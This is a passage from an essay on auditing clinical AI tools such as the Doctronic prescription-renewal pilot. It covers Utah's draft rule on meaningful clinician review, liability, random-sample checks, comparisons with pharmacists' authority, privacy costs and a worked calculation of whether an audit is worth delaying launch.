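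Utah may soon write part of this into law. On 24 November 2026 the state published a draft that distinguishes AI systems by whether a clinician reviews the output before it takes effect. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review would not count as meaningful if the clinician had too little information to judge the output, checked only a sample, or checked after the output had reached the patient. The later phases of the Doctronic pilot would therefore lack meaningful review and could run only under a special agreement with the state, as the pilot does now.

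The rule about too little information is close to what an audit needs, but someone still has to decide how much information is enough. The draft would require hospitals to answer six questions about every AI tool, including its version, its patients and who may act on its output. None of the six covers what the tool cannot observe. The liability rules might still encourage hospitals to find out. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would usually have a defence if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error, which is often the case with a structural gap. The hospital and developer would not have that defence, and patients could still sue them over how they chose and configured the system.

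On this evidence, physician review of every renewal is a sensible limit for now, though reviewers should have the patient's record when they can get it. Whether to relax the limit depends on the drug. Good results in the first phase are a reason to relax it if a patient's answers and dispensing history supply everything a careful clinician would want. If the clinician would also want a blood test, a high agreement rate does not justify relaxing the limit, and the system should not renew the drug without a recent result.

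### Objections

An auditor can't list a channel that nobody has thought of, and a completed table may make people overconfident. But some methods, such as ExpertTest, can detect a gap without identifying it. The organisation can also have clinicians assess a random sample of patients in full and compare their decisions with the system's. If none of 300 decisions would change, the true share that would change is probably below 1%. Getting below 0.1% would take about 3,000 assessments without a change, so the check could still miss rare dangers. Neither method helps if the experts lack the fact as well. These limits are a good reason to be more cautious about decisions that are hard to reverse, even when the table shows no serious gaps.

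The people a system replaces may also lack the same information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that busy clinicians often approve refills with little review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue some refills from dispensing history alone. Requiring an AI system to have a full record would hold it to a standard that several ordinary services don't meet. Auditors should therefore list the information channels of both the current service and the proposed one, and object only where the new system would do worse or where an easy remedy would improve on both.

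But according to the same memo, the comparison can mislead. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, and an emergency physician can examine them. People with limited information often have limited authority too. In Utah, an emergency refill from a pharmacist covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and is meant to fill a gap. A system that can renew a drug for 90 days at a time, more than once, has more authority than the pharmacist, so the pharmacist's lack of a medical record doesn't justify the system's lack of one.

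Extra channels cost money, take patients' time and expose private facts. The value calculation puts a limit on what a channel is worth, and can show that an organisation should leave a gap open or choose a smaller remedy. A recent kidney test may be all the system needs to renew a blood thinner safely, and sharing one result intrudes much less than sharing years of consultations about unrelated problems. Some patients will refuse to share even one result. Recording their reasons, as in the Utah proposal, would at least show whether privacy, inconvenience or the lack of a doctor is the main obstacle.

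An audit may also delay a system that does more good than harm. Doctronic's supporters cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Those figures don't show how much of the problem this system would solve. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

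Whether an audit is worth the delay depends largely on how soon the organisation would discover a gap without it. Suppose a system would handle 10,000 cases a month and reduce the loss by 0.2 per case. Delaying launch by three months for an audit then forgoes a total reduction of 6,000. Suppose also that the audit has a one-in-five chance of finding a fixable gap that adds 0.5 to the loss per case. If the gap would otherwise go unnoticed for two years, the audit prevents a loss of 24,000 on average and is well worth the delay. If complaints would reveal the gap within three months, the audit prevents a loss of at most 3,000 on average, and the organisation would do better to launch the system and monitor it closely.

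Structural gaps tend to stay hidden for a long time, so an audit is often worth the delay. While it runs, the organisation can still let the system advise people who have the channels it lacks, and can grant it authority first over the decisions the gap does not affect. In the chat service, for example, the system could start sending high-risk patients to hospital while nurses still decide who can safely stay at home.
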